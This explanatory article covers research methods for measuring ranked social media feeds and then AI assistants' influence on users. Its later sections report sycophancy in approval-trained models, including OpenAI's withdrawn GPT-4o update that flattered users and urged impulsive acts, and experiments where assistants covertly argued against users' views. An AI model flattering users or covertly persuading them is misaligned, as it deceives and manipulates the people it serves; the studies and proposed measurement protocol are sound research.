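Twitter offered its ranked timeline as a setting in February 2016 and turned it on by default in March. Jönköping University's *The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news* (2024) summarizes a study by Erwan Dujeancourt and Marcel Garz, who tracked engagement with German newspapers' tweets, using the same newspapers' Facebook posts as a comparison group. Within 30 days of the switch, likes on the tweets had increased by 20 percent and retweets by 15 percent.

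Percentage changes are a better comparison than absolute ones when two platforms differ greatly in size. If a newspaper's average tweet goes from 10 likes to 12.6 while its average Facebook post goes from 100 to 105 (invented figures), the effect is 1.26 ÷ 1.05 = 1.20, or a 20 percent increase.

Facebook is a good comparison because a newspaper posts many of the same stories on both platforms. Major news in March 2016 included elections in three German states on the 13th and the terrorist bombings in Brussels on the 22nd. Such stories attract likes on Facebook as well as Twitter, so the comparison removes much of their effect. Some of the effect remains if people turn to Twitter more than Facebook for breaking news.

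Other changes to the two platforms are harder to account for. On 24 February, Facebook introduced reactions such as "love" and "angry" alongside the like button. This might have lowered a count of Facebook likes alone, which would make the increase on Twitter look too large. Twitter was also working on its notifications. Slate's *Twitter’s New Order* (2017) reports that Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, credited the company's modest growth in late 2016 to more relevant notifications as well as the timeline. If some of the work on notifications reached users in the same weeks as the ranked timeline, it may account for some of the extra likes. The 30-day window excludes anything Twitter changed later in the year, but it also prevents the estimate from showing whether the increase lasted.

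An increase is plausible. Fortune (2016) pointed out that month that the chronological timeline had made visibility "fairly random", because users missed whatever appeared long before or after they looked. A ranked feed can show a newspaper's best morning story to someone who logs in at night. The outlets and topics that were already popular gained the most, and sensationalist content gained more than quality news, as one would expect from a model that learns from past engagement.

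More likes don't necessarily mean that news took up more of people's feeds, since a ranked timeline can also raise likes by keeping people on the site longer. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a later experiment that measured these effects separately, reports that people with the ranked timeline used Twitter more but saw fewer tweets with news links. Their engagement with those tweets did not differ significantly from that of people with the chronological timeline, although the difference only narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Later versions of the timeline also added many posts by strangers, which compete with newspapers' posts for space, so the 20 percent figure applies to the ranking used in 2016.

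Many changes to a ranking have no clear launch date. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers the Facebook posts of 40 American national news organizations from January 2016 to February 2025. Reactions to their posts could drop for reasons other than the ranking, so the researchers also examined whether the outlets were posting less and whether reactions to non-news posts had changed.

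Using other posts on the same platform as the comparison group exaggerates the effect of demoting news, because those posts fill the space that news leaves. Suppose news drops from 10 to 5 of every 100 posts in a feed. Other posts rise from 90 to 95, or by about 6 percent, so the estimated fall in news is 53 percent when the true fall is 50 percent. That error is tolerable, but if the demoted posts had filled half the feed, the same calculation would turn a 50 percent fall into a 67 percent one.

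### Comparing people on either side of a birthday

Laws that protect minors let researchers compare people within a single country. Suppose a law bans ranked feeds for people under 18 unless a parent consents. People who will turn 18 next week hardly differ from people who turned 18 last week, except that the older group can have a ranked feed without a parent's consent. Researchers can therefore look for a sudden change in behavior at age 18, a method statisticians call regression discontinuity.

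Researchers plot the outcome against age, fit one line to the people below the cutoff and another to those above it, and measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff. In an invented example, time on an app rises steadily from 67 minutes a day at age 17½ to 70 just before the 18th birthday. It then jumps to 82, an effect of 12 minutes, and rises steadily to 85 by age 18½. Comparing the averages for the two half-years would overstate the effect at 15 minutes (83.5 − 68.5), because use rises with age anyway.

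Some people under 18 will have a ranked feed anyway, because a parent agreed or they gave a false date of birth. If 40 percent of those just under 18 have one, compared with 95 percent of those just over, the birthday changes the feed for 55 percent. Dividing 12 minutes by 0.55 gives an effect of about 22 minutes on those people. This is the same correction for compliance as in the X experiment.

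False birth dates can also bias the comparison. If the teenagers who most want a ranked feed claim to be 18, they are counted as adults, and the groups on either side of the cutoff are no longer alike. An unusually large number of accounts with a stated age just over 18 is a warning sign. Official birth records would solve this, but platforms usually have only the dates users gave them.

The design also requires that nothing else relevant changes on the same birthday. At 18, people can vote, many finish school, and platforms may lift other restrictions on teenage accounts. A jump in political posts could come from any of these. Researchers can subtract the jump at 18 in a place without the law, which removes the effects of changes that happen everywhere at that age.

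The method works best for outcomes that respond within days, such as time spent. If ranking changes opinions gradually, as it may have done during the seven weeks of the X experiment, opinions will not jump at the birthday. Their trend with age would only become steeper afterwards, which is harder to distinguish from the usual changes of growing up.

### Why defaults reveal more than hidden options

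Most people keep whatever feed an app opens on. Suppose a chronological feed cuts use by 10 minutes a day for people who have it. If a law only requires an option in the settings menu and 2 percent of people turn it on, average use in the country falls by 0.2 minutes a day. If the law makes that feed the default and 70 percent keep it, the average falls by 7 minutes. Difference-in-differences could detect a 7-minute drop, but ordinary monthly changes would hide a 0.2-minute drop.

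Dividing by the share of people who use the feed gives 10 minutes in both cases, but it also multiplies any error. If the national estimate is off by 1 minute, the estimated effect per person is off by 1.4 minutes with the default and 50 minutes with the hidden option.

The 2 percent chose their feed, so comparing them directly with everyone else can be misleading. If they already spent 30 minutes a day on the app before switching, while other people spent 60, the chronological feed would appear to reduce use by 30 minutes a day even if it had no effect. In the X experiment, too, people who had been using the chronological feed differed from the rest.

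Comparing the same people before and after they opt out is not much better. Someone who normally spends an hour a day on the app may opt out after an alarming week of 90 minutes a day. If they return to an hour a day the next week, the new feed appears to have cut their use by 30 minutes a day.

A default avoids this problem if researchers compare everyone covered by the law with everyone outside it, whichever feed each person ends up with. This comparison estimates an intention-to-treat effect, as in a randomized experiment. A law that makes everyone choose, with no default, falls between a default and a hidden option. It changes more people's feeds than a hidden option would, but the people who pick each feed are still not comparable, so researchers should compare everyone who had to choose with people who did not.

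### The rules as of December 2026

| Rule | People covered | When it applies | What platforms must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | EU users of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there | From August 2023 for the first group of platforms | Offer at least one option not based on profiling |
| Dutch court orders against Meta | Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands | After a phased rollout, apparently in full by August 2026 | Make switching feeds easy and remember the choice |
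| Australia's Digital Duty of Care | Social media users over 16 | Parliament voted for it on 25 November 2026; a 12-month transition follows | Ask users to choose a default feed and respect the choice |
| California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act | People under 18 without a parent's consent | First for users the platform knows are minors; from 1 January 2027, age checks for the rest | Withhold feeds that select posts using data about the user |
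| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | People under 18 without a parent's consent | 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules | Withhold feeds that select posts using data about the user |

#### The EU and the Netherlands

Researchers could use the EU rule to compare users in the EU with users in Switzerland or the United Kingdom, before and after August 2023. The comparison would be weak for most platforms. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter already had chronological options inside and outside the EU, so the rule changed little about what their users could do. It changed more on TikTok, which gave European users a way to turn off personalization that August. TikTok's alternative feed shows popular videos, which the law allows because a feed can avoid profiling without being chronological. The comparison on TikTok would therefore measure the effect of personalization, not ranking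 itself.

Researchers would need daily records, by country, of how many people used each feed and what they saw. Article 40 of the act lets approved researchers request unpublished data from very large platforms to study risks to society. Even with these data, the effect of the feed choice could be hard to isolate, because few people may have switched and other duties under the act began at the same time, including a ban on using profiling to target advertisements at minors.

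The Dutch case concerns how easily people can find the option. The act requires platforms to let users change feeds directly from the part of the app where posts appear. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court in 2025 for failing to do this. The group's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reports that it won, and that the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the penalty for noncompliance. Meta may not reset a user's choice when they check messages or close the app. Meta has taken the case to the country's highest court.

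Belgium's Dutch speakers are the obvious comparison group, because they share a language with users in the Netherlands but the orders don't cover them. Comparing the two groups would show what happens when an existing option becomes easy to find and stays on. It would not show the effect of a new default, because people in the Netherlands still have to choose the option. Events in only one country could also bias the comparison. For example, the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026 would have changed what Dutch users posted and read, with no equivalent in Belgium.

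The gradual rollout is a bigger difficulty. Bits of Freedom found that at least 4 percent of users still had the old interface two months after many others got the new one. A researcher who treats one day as the start of the change would therefore count many people as having the new interface before they did, which would make its effect look smaller. Meta also often tests two versions of an interface on different groups of users. Bits of Freedom couldn't tell from outside whether an odd screen came from such a test, a bug or incomplete compliance.

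But the delay could also be useful if Meta chose the 4 percent at random. They would then be in effect a temporary holdout, and comparing them with other Dutch users would be better than comparing two countries. If they instead had old phones or hadn't updated their apps, they are no more comparable with other users than people who opt out are. Only Meta's records of who got which version, when and why could show which is true.

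#### Australia

Accounts of the Australian law differ on whether it makes ranked feeds opt-in. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes them as opt-in, while *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) states that users will be able to opt out. The government's *My Feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) describes something closer to a forced choice, in which platforms must send new and existing users a notification asking whether their default feed should include personalized recommendations or show the friends and creators they follow. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred a default without algorithmic content, and such a default would also have made a better natural experiment.

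Many details are still undecided. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that the law lets the minister decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls work. The government's plan specifies which accounts the alternative feed draws on, but not how platforms must order the posts. If Instagram put the most popular posts from followed accounts first and another app put the newest first, Australians who made the same choice would get different kinds of feed, and researchers would have to analyze each app separately.

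New Zealand is the natural comparison, since its people use the same apps in the same language. But it held a general election in November 2026, about a year before Australia's transition period ends, so political posts were probably unusually common there during part of the period researchers would use to check for parallel trends. Researchers could leave out the election months or add other comparison countries, such as Canada. They should also start collecting data well before the deadline, in case platforms introduce the choice early.

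The comparison could test the platforms' claim, which Hutchinson repeats, that engagement always falls with a chronological feed. It could also help measure the effect on supply. If many Australians choose to see only the accounts they follow, politicians there might post more often, or post fewer attacks aimed at strangers. Researchers could compare Australian politicians' public posts with those of New Zealand politicians without any data from the platforms, but they would need to know how many Australians had switched before they could interpret the result.

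Researchers would need data from the platforms to measure exposure and time spent. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, a draft released in September, would let the eSafety Commissioner require platforms to report on specified measures, and publish the reports. Each report would cover between 6 and 24 months. Six-month totals would be too coarse, because a report that began three months before a feed changed would mix data from the old feed and the new one, so the commissioner would have to ask for weekly figures. The draft also provides for data access rules, with penalties for breaking them.

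The feed choice is also only one part of a law that requires platforms to reduce many kinds of harm. If a platform removes more abusive posts in the same month that it sends the notifications, the comparison with New Zealand measures the combined effect of both changes. The minister could make the measurement much better by having platforms send the notifications in several waves, with the order drawn at random. People in later waves would serve as a control group for people in earlier ones, under the same law and the same moderation.

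An age-cutoff design would be less useful in Australia. Since December 2025, platforms there have had to keep people under 16 from having accounts, so turning 16 gives someone access to the whole app, not just a choice of feed. Some younger children also get around the ban, which Malwarebytes' *The push to stop algorithms controlling social media feeds has begun* says "hasn’t gone that well".

#### California and New York

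The two state laws suit the age-cutoff design better, because people under 18 can still have accounts. Researchers could compare Californians just under and just over 18, or compare California's minors with those in a state without such a law. Doing both would help separate the effect of the feed from everything else that changes at 18. Researchers would need reliable ages and locations, records of parental consent, and a log of which feed each person had.

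Both laws also restrict notifications to minors at night, which complicates the comparison. A Californian who turns 18 may start getting the ranked feed and late-night notifications on the same day, and either could increase their time on the app. Twitter's notifications in 2016 created the same problem. Researchers could look at daytime use separately, though someone who was up late on the app may also use it differently the next day.

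The start dates are uncertain too. Technology companies have challenged California's law in court. A federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025, but further rulings could change who has to comply. A platform might also apply one policy to teenagers across the United States, which would leave no state for comparison. When age checks begin in California, adults who refuse them may lose their ranked feed, but they will be a self-selected group, like people who opt out.

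If either law stays in force for years, some teenagers could reach adulthood having used social media only without a ranked feed, a group that no experiment has included. Their follow lists at 18 would have formed mostly without algorithmic influence, unlike the lists behind existing chronological baselines, although search results and friends' reposts would still have affected them. Researchers could then randomly assign some of these adults to a ranked feed and observe something much closer to a first exposure than was possible in the 2023 X experiment.

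## Measuring how AI assistants steer people

A ranked feed picks from posts that people have written, but an AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes its own replies. A researcher therefore has no pool of available posts to compare with what the user saw. The alternatives to a reply are all the other replies the model could have written.

Assistants still resemble ranked feeds in one respect, because companies train them partly on users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes highly scored responses more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects the model's behavior, much as X's weights affect its feed. But X can change a weight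 overnight, while a reward weight takes effect during training and can't be adjusted separately in the finished model.

Conversations with assistants are also private, and users mostly choose the topics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a count by Anthropic of conversations with its assistant Claude. About 0.5 percent of American conversations in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, so even a strongly partisan assistant would rarely have an occasion to show its partisanship.

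Steering is in one way easier to measure in AI assistants than in feeds, because researchers can have another version of the model answer a message that a real user sent. Velez and colleagues replayed old conversations this way to predict how often a modified assistant would bring up a political topic. The method only works for one reply at a time, because a different reply would have led the user to write something else next.

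### Baselines for an assistant

AI assistants have no equivalent of a chronological feed, because no rule as simple as "newest first" can answer a question. Researchers have to compare the assistant with something else, and the effect they measure depends on the comparison they choose.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version | Everything that changed in the update | Both versions may flatter users equally |
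| The same model without training on user feedback | The effect of using approval as an objective | Only the company can build it |
| A model made to stay neutral | The effect of one habit, such as agreeing with the user | Nobody uses this model in daily life |
| Ordinary search | The effect of getting a written answer instead of a list of sources | Search engines rank their results too, and many now add AI-written answers |
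| No assistant | The effect of having an assistant at all | It removes useful help along with any steering |

The easiest baseline for a company is an earlier version of its model, but comparing the two can miss a problem they share. Comparing the model's answers with people's can reveal it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. They used 2,000 posts by people who had asked Reddit whether they were in the wrong and had been judged by other users to be at fault. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases. Reddit users can be wrong about ethics, but comparing one of these models with its predecessor might have shown no difference.

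Companies also retire old versions of their models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Those users could not have served as a control group, because many had kept using it out of attachment.

Removing only the training on user feedback comes closest to the experiments that replaced a feed's objective. The company would have to train a second version of the assistant with the same data and every other signal unchanged. That version might still flatter people, because the raters who provide the other signals may like flattery too.

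Researchers without access to a model's training can compare the ordinary assistant with two known extremes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment with 557 people that compared an unmodified GPT model with feedback designed to confirm people's guesses and feedback designed to disconfirm them.

A comparison group with no assistant can also help researchers separate the effect of having an assistant from the effect of using it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 3,793 British and American adults to no AI advice, advice they had to click for, advice shown by default, or advice that encouraged them to reflect. Whether the AI reduced bias in their decisions depended on its design and the type of bias. As with optional feeds, researchers should compare the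 full assigned groups rather than compare people who clicked with everyone else.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

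The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.80 on the main signal and 0.50 on predicted thumbs-ups. A flattering reply scores 0.60 and 0.75. If thumbs-ups have a weight of 0.5, the candid reply has the higher total, 1.05 to 0.975. If they have a weight of 1, the flattering reply has the higher total, 1.35 to 1.30, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

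Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the model's abilities and behavior, which generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, randomized experiments that give a new version to a small number of users. These tracked thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, choices between pairs of responses, and usage patterns. Four employees said that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

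Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the company's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model based on the positive numbers. In its first statement afterwards, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The A/B test was probably accurate, since users who tried the new version did like it. But it measured approval, which the new signal had trained the model to raise. Instagram's argument that engagement falls without ranking has the same weakness. None of the measures OpenAI lists would show whether the advice was good or what users believed afterwards.

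The baseline was also poor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. If the A/B test compared the April version with the March one, it could have detected only the flattery that the April version added.

Accounts of the cause differ somewhat. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, while OpenAI itself stresses the combination of changes. To find out which is right, the company could train a version with each possible combination. Three changes would require eight versions, including one with none of them.

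OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behavior even when A/B tests look good. That is sensible, since the advice people approve of can differ from good advice even in a single conversation. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Compared with people who got a non-sycophantic version, those who got a sycophantic one rated its responses 9 percent higher in quality, felt 25 percent more in the right, and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship.

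Testing approval over a longer period would help, but it would not be enough. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the model for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People with the relationship-seeking versions were also sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average. A month-long A/B test would have shown that much of the early advantage faded, but a company that tracked only engagement would have missed this sign of attachment.

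### Assistants told to persuade

Most experiments on assistants and political opinion measure how persuasive a model can be when it is told or trained to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

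In everyday use, an AI assistant can persuade someone about a subject only if the subject comes up. Velez and colleagues tested how often that happens by building an assistant and recruiting registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks from August 2026, one group's assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the topic fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

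| | Hidden arguments for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median words in sentences naming the policy | 54 per conversation | 212 |

The hidden campaign had little effect, partly because it reached few people. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the assistant mention basic income. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics story to the app, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end.

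Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the hidden campaign raised the share of people who got at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect by that increase, as in the X experiment, gives 0.068 SD for the people the campaign reached, still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark may persuade less than a long discussion.

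The tenfold gap also depends on timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, while many people in the hidden campaign had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. In a separate test on opinions of social media, an effect of 0.168 SD shrank to 0.101 SD after three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 SD after three weeks, which is six times the hidden campaign's effect instead of ten.

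People in the hidden campaign were slightly more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as the control group during the experiment, so a company that tracked only usage would probably have seen no problem.

The experiment is strong evidence that secret instructions this restrained do little to shift opinion on one issue over eight weeks. It can't show whether ordinary assistants steer opinion, because the control groups used ordinary assistants. If the unmodified models already favored basic income, all three groups would have been exposed to that bias.

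### Reliance and loneliness in everyday use

Researchers can measure the effect of ordinary use by taking the assistant away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from any device.

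Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group (P = 0.03), and this group also reported more in-person contact. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change measurably. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked family or colleagues for help instead of using AI. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

This evidence is suggestive but fragile. The P value implies a standard error of about 0.045, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 SD or more. Dropout is a bigger concern. In the two-week group, 85.9 percent finished the final survey, compared with 74.3 percent in the one-day group, probably because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second only $5.71. Lee bounds, the method used for the X experiment, would require removing 13.5 percent of the finishers in the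 two-week group. Removing the least lonely people would raise the group's average loneliness by about 0.25 SD, more than enough to erase the effect. That is the worst case, and the estimate barely changed when Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for dropout.

The participants also knew which group they were in. The study excluded people who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, so those who depend on assistants most may be missing. The result measures the combined effect of everything an assistant does, so it can't show whether training on approval made anyone lonelier.

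*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of flattery. (This is a different Ibrahim from the one who led the TikTok audit.) Early in 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. People with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, such as ending a friendship. The ordinary model tended to validate users, so the neutral version needed a second pass to remove that language.

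After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral version. They were nearly as inclined to ask the assistant for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They did not spend less time with others or feel less understood by them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three versions, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. The researchers picked topics on which validation could do harm, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary conversations.

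In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed health, careers or relationships said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5 percent of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies. The 16-point difference is a better measure of the effect of discussing a personal problem than the 75.6 percent alone. Those discussions brought no lasting gain in well-being over the chats about hobbies.

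Even a large randomized study can fail to show whether an AI assistant changed people if it lacks a suitable control group. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different topics for four weeks. Loneliness fell slightly across the groups, but everyone had a chatbot, so the season could have caused the drop. Heavier users were lonelier, which could mean that use causes loneliness or that lonely people talk to chatbots more. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a five-day study of 992 people. Several changes that might have been credited to personalization came mostly from using any assistant repeatedly.

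### Why a sudden switch is not enough

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the switch as a natural experiment and analyzes posts from the first 48 hours. Of the Japanese posts, 78.4 percent expressed attachment to the old model, compared with 38.2 percent of the English ones. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 27.2 percent of posts on that Reddit forum in the week after the release included at least one of three common complaints about GPT-5.

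These posts show that outsiders can notice a model change quickly, but they don't measure its effect on the average user, because people who miss a model have more reason to post than people who don't care. There was also no comparable group whose model stayed the same, so the switch isn't a natural experiment by the definition used for feeds. If OpenAI had kept a random 1 percent of users on GPT-4o for another six months, a survey of both groups would have been far more informative.

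### A protocol for measuring an assistant's influence

The following design measures the effect of approval-based training. It requires a company to provide two versions of the assistant that differ only in that training.

1. Before the study, register the outcomes, the main comparison and the smallest effect worth detecting. Include at least one outcome that the assistant's training doesn't target, such as whether users' factual beliefs are accurate.

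2. Create a holdout by model version. Assign accounts at random and keep both versions fixed, including their instructions, memory and search tools. Use new accounts where possible, since regular users have already had months or years of approval-trained assistants.

3. Halfway through, switch a random half of each group to the other version, as shown below. This tests whether switching the training's influence on and off has equal and opposite effects, which on X it did not. Unlike on X, chance also decides where people start.

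| Group | Weeks 1 to 12 | Weeks 13 to 24 | From week 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline throughout | Without approval training | Without approval training | Without approval training |
| Switched on | Without approval training | With approval training | Without approval training |
| Approval-trained throughout | With approval training | With approval training | Without approval training |
| Switched off | With approval training | Without approval training | Without approval training |

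4. Record what the assistant said. Put the same test questions to both versions every week, many times each, because a model's answers vary. With users' consent, also score a sample of real conversations for accuracy, one-sidedness and agreement. Cheng and colleagues' measure of agreement is the number of replies that explicitly affirm the user's action, divided by the number that explicitly affirm or don't affirm it. Human judges should check a sample of the scores.

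5. Survey users before the start and at weeks 12 and 24. Ask what they believe, whether they followed the assistant's advice, whom they would ask for help, and how lonely they are. Keep their ratings of the assistant separate from these outcomes.

6. After week 24, give everyone the version without approval training, and survey them again two weeks and three months later. The group that had approval training throughout would show whether its effects outlast it.

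7. Log every change to either version, with its date, content and the groups affected. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a 24-week study could easily run into two. If a safety fix can't wait, apply it to all groups at once. Velez and colleagues added features to their app during their experiment, but did so for everyone and reported the dates, which is what the 2020 Facebook study lacked for Meta's emergency changes.

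8. Give outside researchers access to both versions, the assignment records and the change log, and let them run their own analysis code. They need actual conversations only from users who consent, and could work on these in a secure system that the company doesn't control.

Without a company's help, outsiders can ask each new public version of an assistant the same questions, build their own assistant, or pay people to stop using one. They can't use these methods to isolate the effect of approval training, because they can't obtain a version of the company's assistant trained without it.

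### How many people the study needs

The sample-size formula from the Facebook experiment gives the number of people per group for an effect of 0.05 SD:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² = 15.68 ÷ 0.0025 = 6,272

Four groups of about 6,300 people make about 25,000. If a fifth of them drop out, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, each group has to start with about 7,800, or 31,000 altogether. In 2020, 1.3 percent of the users Meta invited accepted, and at that rate, recruiting 31,000 people would require inviting 2.4 million. A large assistant has enough users for this, but most start-ups and university teams don't.

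As in the Facebook experiment, adjusting for earlier answers can make the study much smaller. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, 1,154 people from the hidden campaign and 1,412 from the other groups answered the final survey. The standard error was 0.018 SD, but would have been about 0.040 SD without the adjustment. This implies that earlier answers explained roughly four-fifths of the variance, which would cut the required sample from 6,300 to about 1,300 people per group. The saving would be smaller for opinions people haven't formed yet.

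A study needs more people if some users never discuss the topic. If only 60 percent do, an effect of 0.05 SD on them averages 0.03 SD across all users, and each group needs about 17,400 people. Comparing the effect of switching on with the effect of switching off also takes more people than measuring either one, because both estimates contain random error. To detect a difference of 0.05 SD between the sizes of the two effects, each group needs about 12,500 people.

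### Where the lessons from feeds may fail

On X, the effects of ranking may have persisted after it was turned off because people had followed new accounts. An assistant has no follow list, so any lasting effect would have to come from users' beliefs and habits, or from what the assistant has stored about them. To test whether this stored memory matters, researchers could delete it for a random half of the users who switch versions, much as they could restore people's old follow lists on X. Some effects don't require memory, though. Ibrahim and colleagues' assistants kept no memory between conversations, and people still felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic one.

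Spillover may be less of a problem in a holdout for an assistant than it was in Twitter's, because one user's private chat doesn't appear in anyone else's. But people paste AI-written text into emails, school essays and posts, and a study of individual users wouldn't measure the effect on people who read that text.

Engagement is also harder to interpret with assistants. A long session on a feed usually means that the feed held someone's attention, but a long chat may mean that the assistant kept getting the answer wrong. Message counts can also miss differences in how people feel about assistants. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports user studies in which people had about as many exchanges with an objective assistant (3.57 on average) as with a strongly sycophantic one (3.28), but rated the objective one much lower for respect (3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47).

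A feed shows posts by many authors who disagree with one another, while an assistant's answers all come from the same model. A slight bias in its training could push every conversation on a topic in the same direction. Researchers who find a small average effect on opinion should therefore check whether users' opinions have become more alike, which a comparison of group averages would not show.
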